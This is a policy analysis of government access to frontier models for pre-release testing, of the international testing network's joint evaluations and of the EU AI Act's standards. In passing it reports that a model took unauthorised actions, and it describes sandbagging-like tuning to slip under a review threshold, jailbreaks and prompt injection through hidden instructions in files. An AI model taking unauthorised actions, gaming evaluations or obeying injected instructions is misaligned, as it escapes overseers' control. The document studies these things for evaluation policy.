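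AISI could not fully make up for this by testing the public version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Fable 5.1 than on the restricted version of the same model, as it had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A tester with only Fable 5.1 can learn how well the safeguards work, but much less about what the model could do for an attacker who got past them.

AISI still had access to other American models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week.

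On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until the US had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so it is well supported that the request was made. The date of the request is less clear. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kelly linked the request to these launches, but a request made after them could have changed little about those models' pre-release tests.

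On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed course and developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. It credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The evidence for this is weaker, because Reuters repeated the Telegraph's account without confirming it, and the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to its questions (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

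### American security and shared risk

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes two reasons the senior official gave Politico for the request. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

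The security reason, which an official had also given for the June export controls, has some merit. Each additional group with access to a lightly restricted model increases the risk that someone will steal access or leak a finding. The June executive order had required agencies to improve the defences of government networks, and a few weeks' head start would help them do that. British users, including hospitals, might also benefit if American defenders find a flaw in a common operating system and its maker repairs it.

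But the argument holds only if AISI adds noticeably to the danger, and the official offered no evidence that it did. The companies may be an easier target. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that they lacked the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, a hostile intelligence service could steal the models directly from the developers, and keeping AISI out for a month would do little to prevent that.

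The second reason is about ownership, so it would apply equally to a model with no hacking ability. It also helps explain why Britain got no exemption despite its long record of cooperation.

Britain had set out its position earlier in the month, when the Mythos 5.1 story broke. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. This is hard to dispute for software, since both countries run many of the same programs. But it does not fully answer the American request, because the White House had asked to test first, not to be the only tester. The British case is stronger if a second tester finds things that the first misses. AISI had recently described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, meaning that the model had taken actions nobody had authorised. Such findings can help American officials too, but they are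 most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. The United States therefore also loses out if Britain has to wait until there is no time left to test before the launch.

### Who was responsible for the lost access

No law required the companies to comply. The executive order does not authorise licensing or preclearance, the June export controls had ended, and none of the reports mentions a new legal instrument. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but Politico and Reuters describe a request.

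AI companies still have reason to comply with a request from the White House. Anthropic had learned from the Commerce Department's June letter what officials could do if they lost patience. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the administration's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the companies' lists of early-access partners now need government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

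The companies nonetheless had some choice. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra at around the time that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The public evidence does not show whether the request had not yet reached OpenAI, US officials had already finished testing Astra, or the two companies read the government's wishes differently. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners", which suggests that it was already following official preferences more than three weeks before Politico's report. It may have acted on a request that was not yet public, or been cautious after June. Butcher says that the White House's instruction prompted the decision on Mythos 5.1, but this is uncertain because the date of the request is unknown.

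AISI was easy to exclude because it had no legal power to demand a model. Once a company declined, AISI could only ask ministers to lobby. A British statute could change that, though perhaps by less than it seems. If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, the condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1 in early September, when Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. If a model were on sale in both countries, Britain might demand access while the United States asked the company to refuse, or even imposed an export control to prevent it. The company would probably side with the United States, which could shut down its main business, although it would then lose its British customers. The legislation that Narayan was preparing in October covered the duty of infrastructure operators to report AI-related breaches, not model testing.

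The reversal is the best available evidence about which cause mattered most. AISI gained no new powers between September and October, and neither company announced a change in its policy on outside testing. The White House reportedly changed its position, and access then returned. This suggests that the US request was the main reason AISI lost access to the models it covered, and that the request worked so easily because AISI lacked legal power. The cause is less certain for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic's own caution may have been enough.

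This case does not clearly answer whether national regulation limits collaboration. No binding rule blocked the cooperation, but the evaluation regime contributed to the problem because it had already established that American officials would see a model before any other trusted partner. The request applied that sequence to an ally. A published law might have treated Britain no better, but AISI could have read it, planned around the 30 days and asked for an exception before a model was due.

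AISI appears to have kept its access since October. The Foreign Office told Parliament on 3 December that AISI was still testing models before release, which supports the Telegraph's account. Its answer does not show how long AISI gets with each model or whether it always waits for the Americans to finish. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, in November. The company's page about the model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes access for vetted organisations and does not mention AISI, but product pages seldom list outside testers. The arrangement is still informal on both sides, so the White House could make the same request before the next release.

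### Why secret tests are hard to compare

Restored access lets AISI run its own tests, but AISI still does not learn what the NSA found or how. Suppose the NSA puts a new model above its threshold, while AISI tests the same model and finds little to worry about. To find out why, AISI would have to repeat the American test under the same conditions. If any of those conditions is secret, AISI cannot tell whether the results really conflict or differ only because the methods did.

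The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. If a model breaks into a certain practice network in 20% of its attempts, a laboratory that allows one attempt per test will record a success rate of about 20%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts, and counts the test as a success if any of them works, will record about 89%, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Both figures are correct. To reconcile them, an official would need to know how many attempts each laboratory allowed and how it counted success, not only that one country's testers raised an alarm and the other's did not.

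Published results can have the same problem, but readers can see it. On its page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic lists a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic explains in a note that each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. The 15-point gap may partly reflect how difficult those tasks were, and a careful reader will discount it. Most foreign officials would receive a classified result without such a note, if they received it at all.

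The executive order reduces a model's scores to a yes-or-no decision about whether the model is covered, so a model just above the threshold gets the same label as one far above it. Another government that learned only the label could not use it to set its own threshold or check whether the NSA had changed the threshold between models.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so published tasks and solutions can end up in the training data. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could also tune a model to score just below the threshold and avoid the review. Realistic hacking tasks may also contain unrepaired flaws, or methods that the NSA knows only from spying. Publishing those would help attackers and expose intelligence sources.

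These reasons apply mainly to the tasks, the solutions and perhaps the precise threshold. They are much weaker for the number of attempts, the kinds of tools the model may use, or the rule for scoring a partial success. They hardly apply to the procedure in the August framework, such as who reviews a model and which partners may see it next. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. The White House chose to withhold it, and Forlini notes that it is unclear whether officials did so for security or to avoid outside input.

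Officials could also keep the American tasks secret from the public but show them to AISI staff with security clearance. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have exchanged classified intelligence for decades. If that would reveal too much, each government could run its own secret test on the same older model, already on sale to the public, and tell the other the score. If AISI knew that this model scored 30% on the American test and 50% on its own, it could interpret later American scores with more confidence, although the comparison would become less reliable as new models developed different strengths. Neither government would have to reveal its tasks, but the NSA would have to share scores, which the June order leaves to the NSA's discretion.

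## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

The British and American institutes belonged to the same international network throughout the 2026 disputes over access to American models. The network had run joint tests since 2024. Its ten members have very different AI laws, and none had to change them to take part. The tests also showed how much competent institutes' scores for the same model can differ, and identical laws would not prevent those differences.

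### Ten members with different mandates

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its initial members were safety institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and the US was its first chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the US government hoped the network would help "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

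In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: AI safety research, common testing practices, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members planned to act "in line with our mandates" and to share results "as appropriate". This wording allowed governments with different laws to join, but it also let each one withhold any result. At the same time, the US government announced a domestic taskforce, which included the NSA, to test models for national security risks. The most sensitive American tests were therefore likely to stay outside the network from the start.

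The members have different roles at home. The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office, a regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. AISI tests models but cannot compel a developer to hand one over. Australia drew on researchers at its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing power of its own.

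CAISI has the most openly national mandate. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it said it took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Other governments presumably pursue their own interests too, though they seldom say so when publishing a scientific consensus. This aim need not distort the science. So far CAISI's clearest influence has come from writing detailed testing guidance early, which other members could have rejected if it were poor. Conflict is more likely over questions that better measurement cannot settle, such as which risks deserve a test.

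In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AISI and CAISI had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

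### The joint exercises

The network has published three rounds of joint testing, the last of them in two strands.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Public tests of school maths, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual safeguards, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore for all ten, plus Japan for Japanese and Australia for Mandarin |
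| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | One closed and one open model, both anonymous | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two open models, both anonymous | 119 hacking puzzles, ten attempts at each | UK, EU and Australia |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two language models. Some were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property theft or exposing private information, and others were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of each language then checked the labels. According to the human checks,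 one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

The July 2025 exercise moved on to agents, which are models that use tools such as email or file search to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of task. Some were openly harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport, and others were innocent but involved a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. The two models tested behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These rates are well below those of the earlier exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail a harmless task by using a tool badly. Canada's reviewers found that agents sometimes left harmful tasks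 unfinished in Farsi because they could not work the tools. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

In every round, the members cared more about how to test together than about the scores.

### How honest testers reach different scores

In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model on the same set of school maths problems, GSM8K, and got different scores. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and Singapore's 89.9%.

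The institutes exchanged code and logs and found two causes. One was the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, which determined how long it could reason. The other was the way the software extracted the final answer from that reasoning. Once the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The error rate in the first test was more than two and a half times the corrected rate.

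A bug caused part of that gap, but the pilot's reading test, SQuAD2.0, produced a larger one because the teams chose different methods. Singapore's institute scored the model at 77.5, Britain's at 73.3 and America's at 82.7. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. No team was wrong, since the American score is probably closer to what a determined user can get from the model, and the British score to what a casual user would get.

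Whether a model passes a test can depend on whether another model or a person judges its answers. In the multilingual exercise, Japan's institute compared a judge model's labels with those of its own staff on 400 answers in Japanese. The judge model found 41 answers unacceptable, while the staff found 81, including all 41 of those. The tested model's acceptability rate was therefore 89.75% under the judge model and 79.75% under the staff. If two countries both required 85%, a country that relied on the judge model would approve the tested model and one that relied on people would reject it, based on the same 400 answers.

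The human figure is also imperfect. Japan's staff could see the judge's verdicts while grading, which may have made them more likely to agree. Disagreement was much higher for the agent tasks, where the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. Depending on the language, it ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Agents' actions are also harder to grade than a single answer, so keeping the verdicts separate probably explains only part of the increase. People also disagree with one another, and South Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

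The rule for counting attempts can matter even more. In the cybersecurity strand, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in a set called Intercode on some of its ten attempts but not on others. A tester who counts a puzzle as solved after a single success would score the model 57 percentage points higher than one who requires success on every attempt, using identical transcripts.

Institutes cannot correct for differences in test settings with a fixed conversion table, because the right correction depends on the model and the test. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the harder set of puzzles, which suggested that the limit was holding it back. But when testers doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, it solved almost no more puzzles, although the same kind of setting had clearly affected the maths scores. Temperature, which controls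 how random a model's choices are, affected only one of the two models. That model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. Seah and colleagues' closing summary attributes this sensitivity to the other model, which contradicts their own detailed figures.

Faults in the test itself also lower scores. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts at Intercode and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

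National law caused at least one of the disagreements. A Canadian reviewer who checked answers in Cantonese pointed out that a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation in Canada, where protection for his work ended at the start of 2016. In Britain, copyright lasts until 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A model that reproduced the whole poem could reasonably pass in one country and fail in the other, however carefully the testers aligned their settings. Similar conflicts could arise over privacy or speech laws, but most of the reported disagreements in these exercises came from technique and judgement.

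### Who controlled the tests

Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Several others ran some tests of their own, but there is no public record that Kenya or Canada ran any. Kenya's role grew, with its staff checking answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method.

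This division of labour affects quality as well as fairness. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They accept that public reports may omit some of the work and that Canada, a rich country, may have chosen its role. National rules are unlikely to explain the division, because most of the models were open. Computing power, staff time or an agreement to share out the work would explain it better.

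Because the exercises used mainly open models, they also avoided the obstacle that made AISI lose its early access to a new Anthropic model in September 2026. None of the results could block a release.

The United States did not take part in the third round, although the cybersecurity testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after that round.

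### From San Diego to the guidance of July 2026

Since then, the network has concentrated on written guidance. The principles that members agreed in San Diego, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, follow closely from what had gone wrong in the exercises. Testers should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- publish their methods and reasons in enough detail for others to repeat the work;
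- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Members left five questions open: whether every test needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm), what to prioritise when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, and what information to share.

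The question about sharing matters most for cooperation between governments. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since favoured as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous material such as biological or cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside testers who use existing tests and grade the results with software. It builds heavily on draft guidance from NIST, so in this case one country's voluntary document made agreement easier.

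The guidance's advice on comparing models would have helped in the pilot. It recommends always scoring different models' answers by the same criteria, but it allows testers to vary the prompts and settings to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. By that standard, the American team's extra work on the reading test was legitimate, but anyone comparing its score with the British one should know about that work. The guidance also recommends checking judge models against human labels, keeping full logs, and recording the model version, the company hosting it and every relevant setting.

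Another recommendation is to divide a test's questions into separate groups. As a starting point, testers would use a handful to explore, 70–80% to refine their prompts and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This prevents them from tuning prompts to the questions they report, but scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a tester keeps 125 of 500 questions for the final score, a score of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. Two institutes that divide the questions differently could get noticeably different scores by chance alone. They could avoid this by agreeing on the division beforehand, but the guidance only recommends that each tester document its own.

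The document leaves out a great deal. It does not cover how to design new tests or how to interpret results. It also excludes:

- attempts to get past a model's safeguards;
- agents, although many of its practices apply to them;
- assessments that need specialist experts;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- studies of how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search;
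- open-world evaluations, a newer type of test.

AISI's work on Fable 5's safeguards falls under the first exclusion, and its finding that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions falls largely under the second and fourth. The guidance therefore leaves out much of the testing that governments disagreed about in 2026. It also does not oblige members to accept each other's results.

### Measurement in place of safety

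These omissions give some support to the criticism that the network avoided conflict by retreating from safety to measurement. In 2024 its members wrote about minimising harm and planned to work on shared ways of interpreting tests. By 2026 the network had dropped "safety" from its name and left interpretation outside the scope of the guidance. Political pressure was visible within a week of the launch, when Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about the American institute's future and Britain's apparent reluctance to make testing compulsory would hamper cooperation.

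The timing fits this account only in part. The network concentrated on method from the start, when the Biden administration was still in office. The pilot used school maths, and its organisers said they were not seeking new findings about safety. Since July 2025, however, members have stopped publishing joint tests of harmful behaviour such as fraud and hacking, which does look like a narrowing. There is no direct evidence that they stopped to keep the United States in the group. Limited staff, or the work of writing the guidance, could also explain it.

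Defenders can reply that comparable measurement has to come first, and the pilot is their best evidence. If three institutes can differ by more than six points on school maths, a developer could easily attack a joint warning about its model's hacking ability. Agreed methods would also help countries whose laws differ, because each could apply its own threshold to the same score.

This is a good argument for starting with measurement, but not for stopping there. Methods for grading question-and-answer tests solve only part of the problem of testing agents, whose scores also depend on the tools, the number of attempts and faults in the environment. Members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance, which is consistent with the defenders' account, but they have made no similar commitment on interpretation. Even with perfect measurement, governments would still have to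 decide how much danger is too much, and differences between their laws matter most in that decision.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

Two members of the network can sometimes do joint testing that a group of ten cannot. In November 2024, the American and British institutes shared results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This was closer to what regulators need than anything in the network's pilot, because it examined the risks of a new commercial model. But it depended on Anthropic's consent and on good relations between the two governments. The institutes have continued to cooperate on technical work, and in 2026 AISI and CAISI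 produced a joint paper on how to analyse the logs of AI tests.

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after the report that Washington had dropped its request to test models before AISI. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will develop compatible security standards, share more information about AI risks, and hold regular exchanges on models' abilities and testing methods. Their commitment to joint testing is weaker, since they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

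The most useful part may be the plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This gives the British and Canadian institutes a way to share findings too dangerous to publish. The wider network lacks such a route because most of its members are outside the Five Eyes. The two institutes would still usually need an American developer's agreement to run a coordinated test before release.

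## The EU AI Act and its own technical standards

The European Commission belongs to the same testing network as the British and Canadian institutes, but it also enforces the EU AI Act, which obliges developers to cooperate. The Act relies on technical standards that European committees write for it, sometimes where an international standard already exists. If binding rules pull countries away from common standards, the effect should be visible in the EU.

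### How a standard gains legal force

The Act sets broad rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify, for example, how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be. Standards supply the methods for meeting these requirements, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how those standards acquire legal force.

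In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend as observers but do not write the text. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

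Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that suspects a breach then has to prove that the system does not comply. Providers may use another method, but they must justify it and supply the evidence themselves. Most will probably prefer the standard, which gives its drafters considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

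Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. This could be quicker, but it would give foreigners less say. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the national bodies of 34 countries as members of CEN and CENELEC. Seven of those countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, are outside the EU. American and Chinese standards bodies have no vote. The European Ombudsman has also questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is.

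### Why the Commission passed over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, which the international committee SC 42 published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission requested a new standard for this instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, because it thought that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act.

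*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the objection. It found that international standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It also called for standards to cover products as well as the organisations behind them. Under the WTO's TBT Agreement, this amounts to arguing that the international standard would be inappropriate for the Act's purpose.

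JTC 21 released its alternative for comment in October 2025 as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), where "pr" marks a draft. The two documents differ most on these points, with clause numbers in brackets:

| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risks count | Risks to the organisation's objectives, together with consequences for individuals and society (6.1) | Risks from each AI system to people's health, safety and fundamental rights (8.1) |
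| Who decides what is acceptable | The organisation, by criteria it sets (6.1) | The provider, within what the law requires (4.2, 4.4) |
| Product or organisation | The organisation's management of AI, with controls it selects from an annex (6.1, 8) | A management system, plus the design, testing and supply of each product (8.3, 8.4, 9) |
| Documents | Those the standard names and those the organisation finds necessary (7.5) | A file on the management system for auditors and authorities (4.5), plus a technical file and instructions for each AI system (8.7) |
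| After the sale | Review of the management system (9, 10), with optional controls for monitoring products and reporting incidents | Monitoring of each product and reports of serious incidents to authorities (9.4, 9.5) |

ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft differ less over whose risks count than the Commission's objection suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider harm to outsiders, but lets them weigh that harm by their own criteria. In the European draft, "quality" means compliance with the law.

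Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and tests show that it ranks older applicants lower. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would record the possible harm, judge it by its own criteria and show an auditor that it had followed its process. Under the European draft, it would also need a test plan for that product with limits for acceptable results, a technical file that a regulator could examine, and a system for monitoring the software after sale. If the software broke laws that protect applicants' fundamental rights, the company would have to report this as a serious incident.

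But the draft lets the provider choose the limits, so two companies could both follow the standard while accepting very different gaps between older and younger applicants. A foreign regulator who knows that a company complies with EN 18286 still knows little about how its product performs.

The documents also overlap a good deal. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and only a few have no counterpart, mainly the strategy for legal compliance and the clause on operation and control. The annex understates the overlap, because a note in the operation clause describes its rules for documenting failures as identical to a passage in ISO/IEC 42001. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, concluded that most organisations could "adapt rather than rebuild" their existing systems. This is fairly credible because CMS would earn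 more from clients who had to rebuild, but it is based on comparing clauses, not actual costs.

It is less clear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives. A revised request from the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, while EN 18286 deals mostly with Article 17. The draft standard nonetheless lists most of Article 17 among the provisions it is meant to satisfy. It covers the risk-management part only if the provider also has a risk system that meets Article 9. JTC 21 was still writing a separate standard for that system.

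### The international standards that Europe kept

An agreement with ISO allows CEN to adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers to use them where they fit. CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of inference and machine learning from ISO/IEC 22989. Two standards planned in support of the Act, on logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and on testing language-processing systems (ISO/IEC 23282), are also international projects.

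European committees wrote their own documents on risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, robustness and the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. A separate European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, began as a British code. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre expected some of the European documents to borrow from international work, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. They ruled out relying on guidance alone, because a document with only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

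Europe has therefore mostly kept international standards for vocabulary and some technical methods, and written its own where the Act chooses whose interests come first. This is fairly good for joint testing, which depends more on common terms and methods than on a common view of acceptable risk. JTC 21 is also preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which it submitted for comment in November 2025. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists publication for January 2028. Europe may then have two management standards for AI, one for general use and one for showing compliance with the Act.

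### The late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. By late 2024, Joint Research Centre researchers were reporting delays, which they attributed to committee disputes over what new work to start and how much it should cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed late AI standards to skip the final vote if national bodies had backed the draft at the comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), drafters would leave any comments for the next version under this exceptional measure. This saves months but delays any response to a national body's good objection.

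EN 18286 apparently went through a final vote anyway, since CEN's catalogue lists one that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first published standard written for the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Many of the other standards are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development, though not all of them support the Act.

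Meanwhile, legislators had postponed the rules. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason and member states' slowness in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements as another. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. Its text, which is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes the timetable as follows:

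| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

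Providers therefore do not need EN 18286 until December 2027 at the earliest. Because of the delay, nobody has yet had to comply with the Act's quality-management rules, so most statements about their cost to foreign companies are forecasts.

The Omnibus also deals with duplication among the EU's own laws, which can evidently force repeated work even though a single legislature writes them. A high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products generally, will under certain conditions count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also request standards that let companies show compliance with the AI Act and older product laws together.

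### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The standards requested from CEN and CENELEC do not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

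Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in place of standards. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. It is voluntary and does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, but it is a recognised way for them to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

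The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must write a framework for managing these risks and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model. It must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

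Outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security. They do not have to be European, so AISI or an American laboratory could do the work. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to accept foreign testers, which the international network's voluntary exercises did not. But it cannot override another country's restrictions. If the US export order of June 2026 had come before Fable 5's release, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let a European evaluator test the model. A developer in that position might have tried to use the exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, and the Commission would have had to decide whether to accept that.

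The Omnibus made the Code harder to impose on companies that refuse it. The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Under the new wording, the Commission can only assess the Code and publish its conclusions. Meta must still obey the Act, but the Commission can no longer use Article 56 to extend the Code to it.

### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

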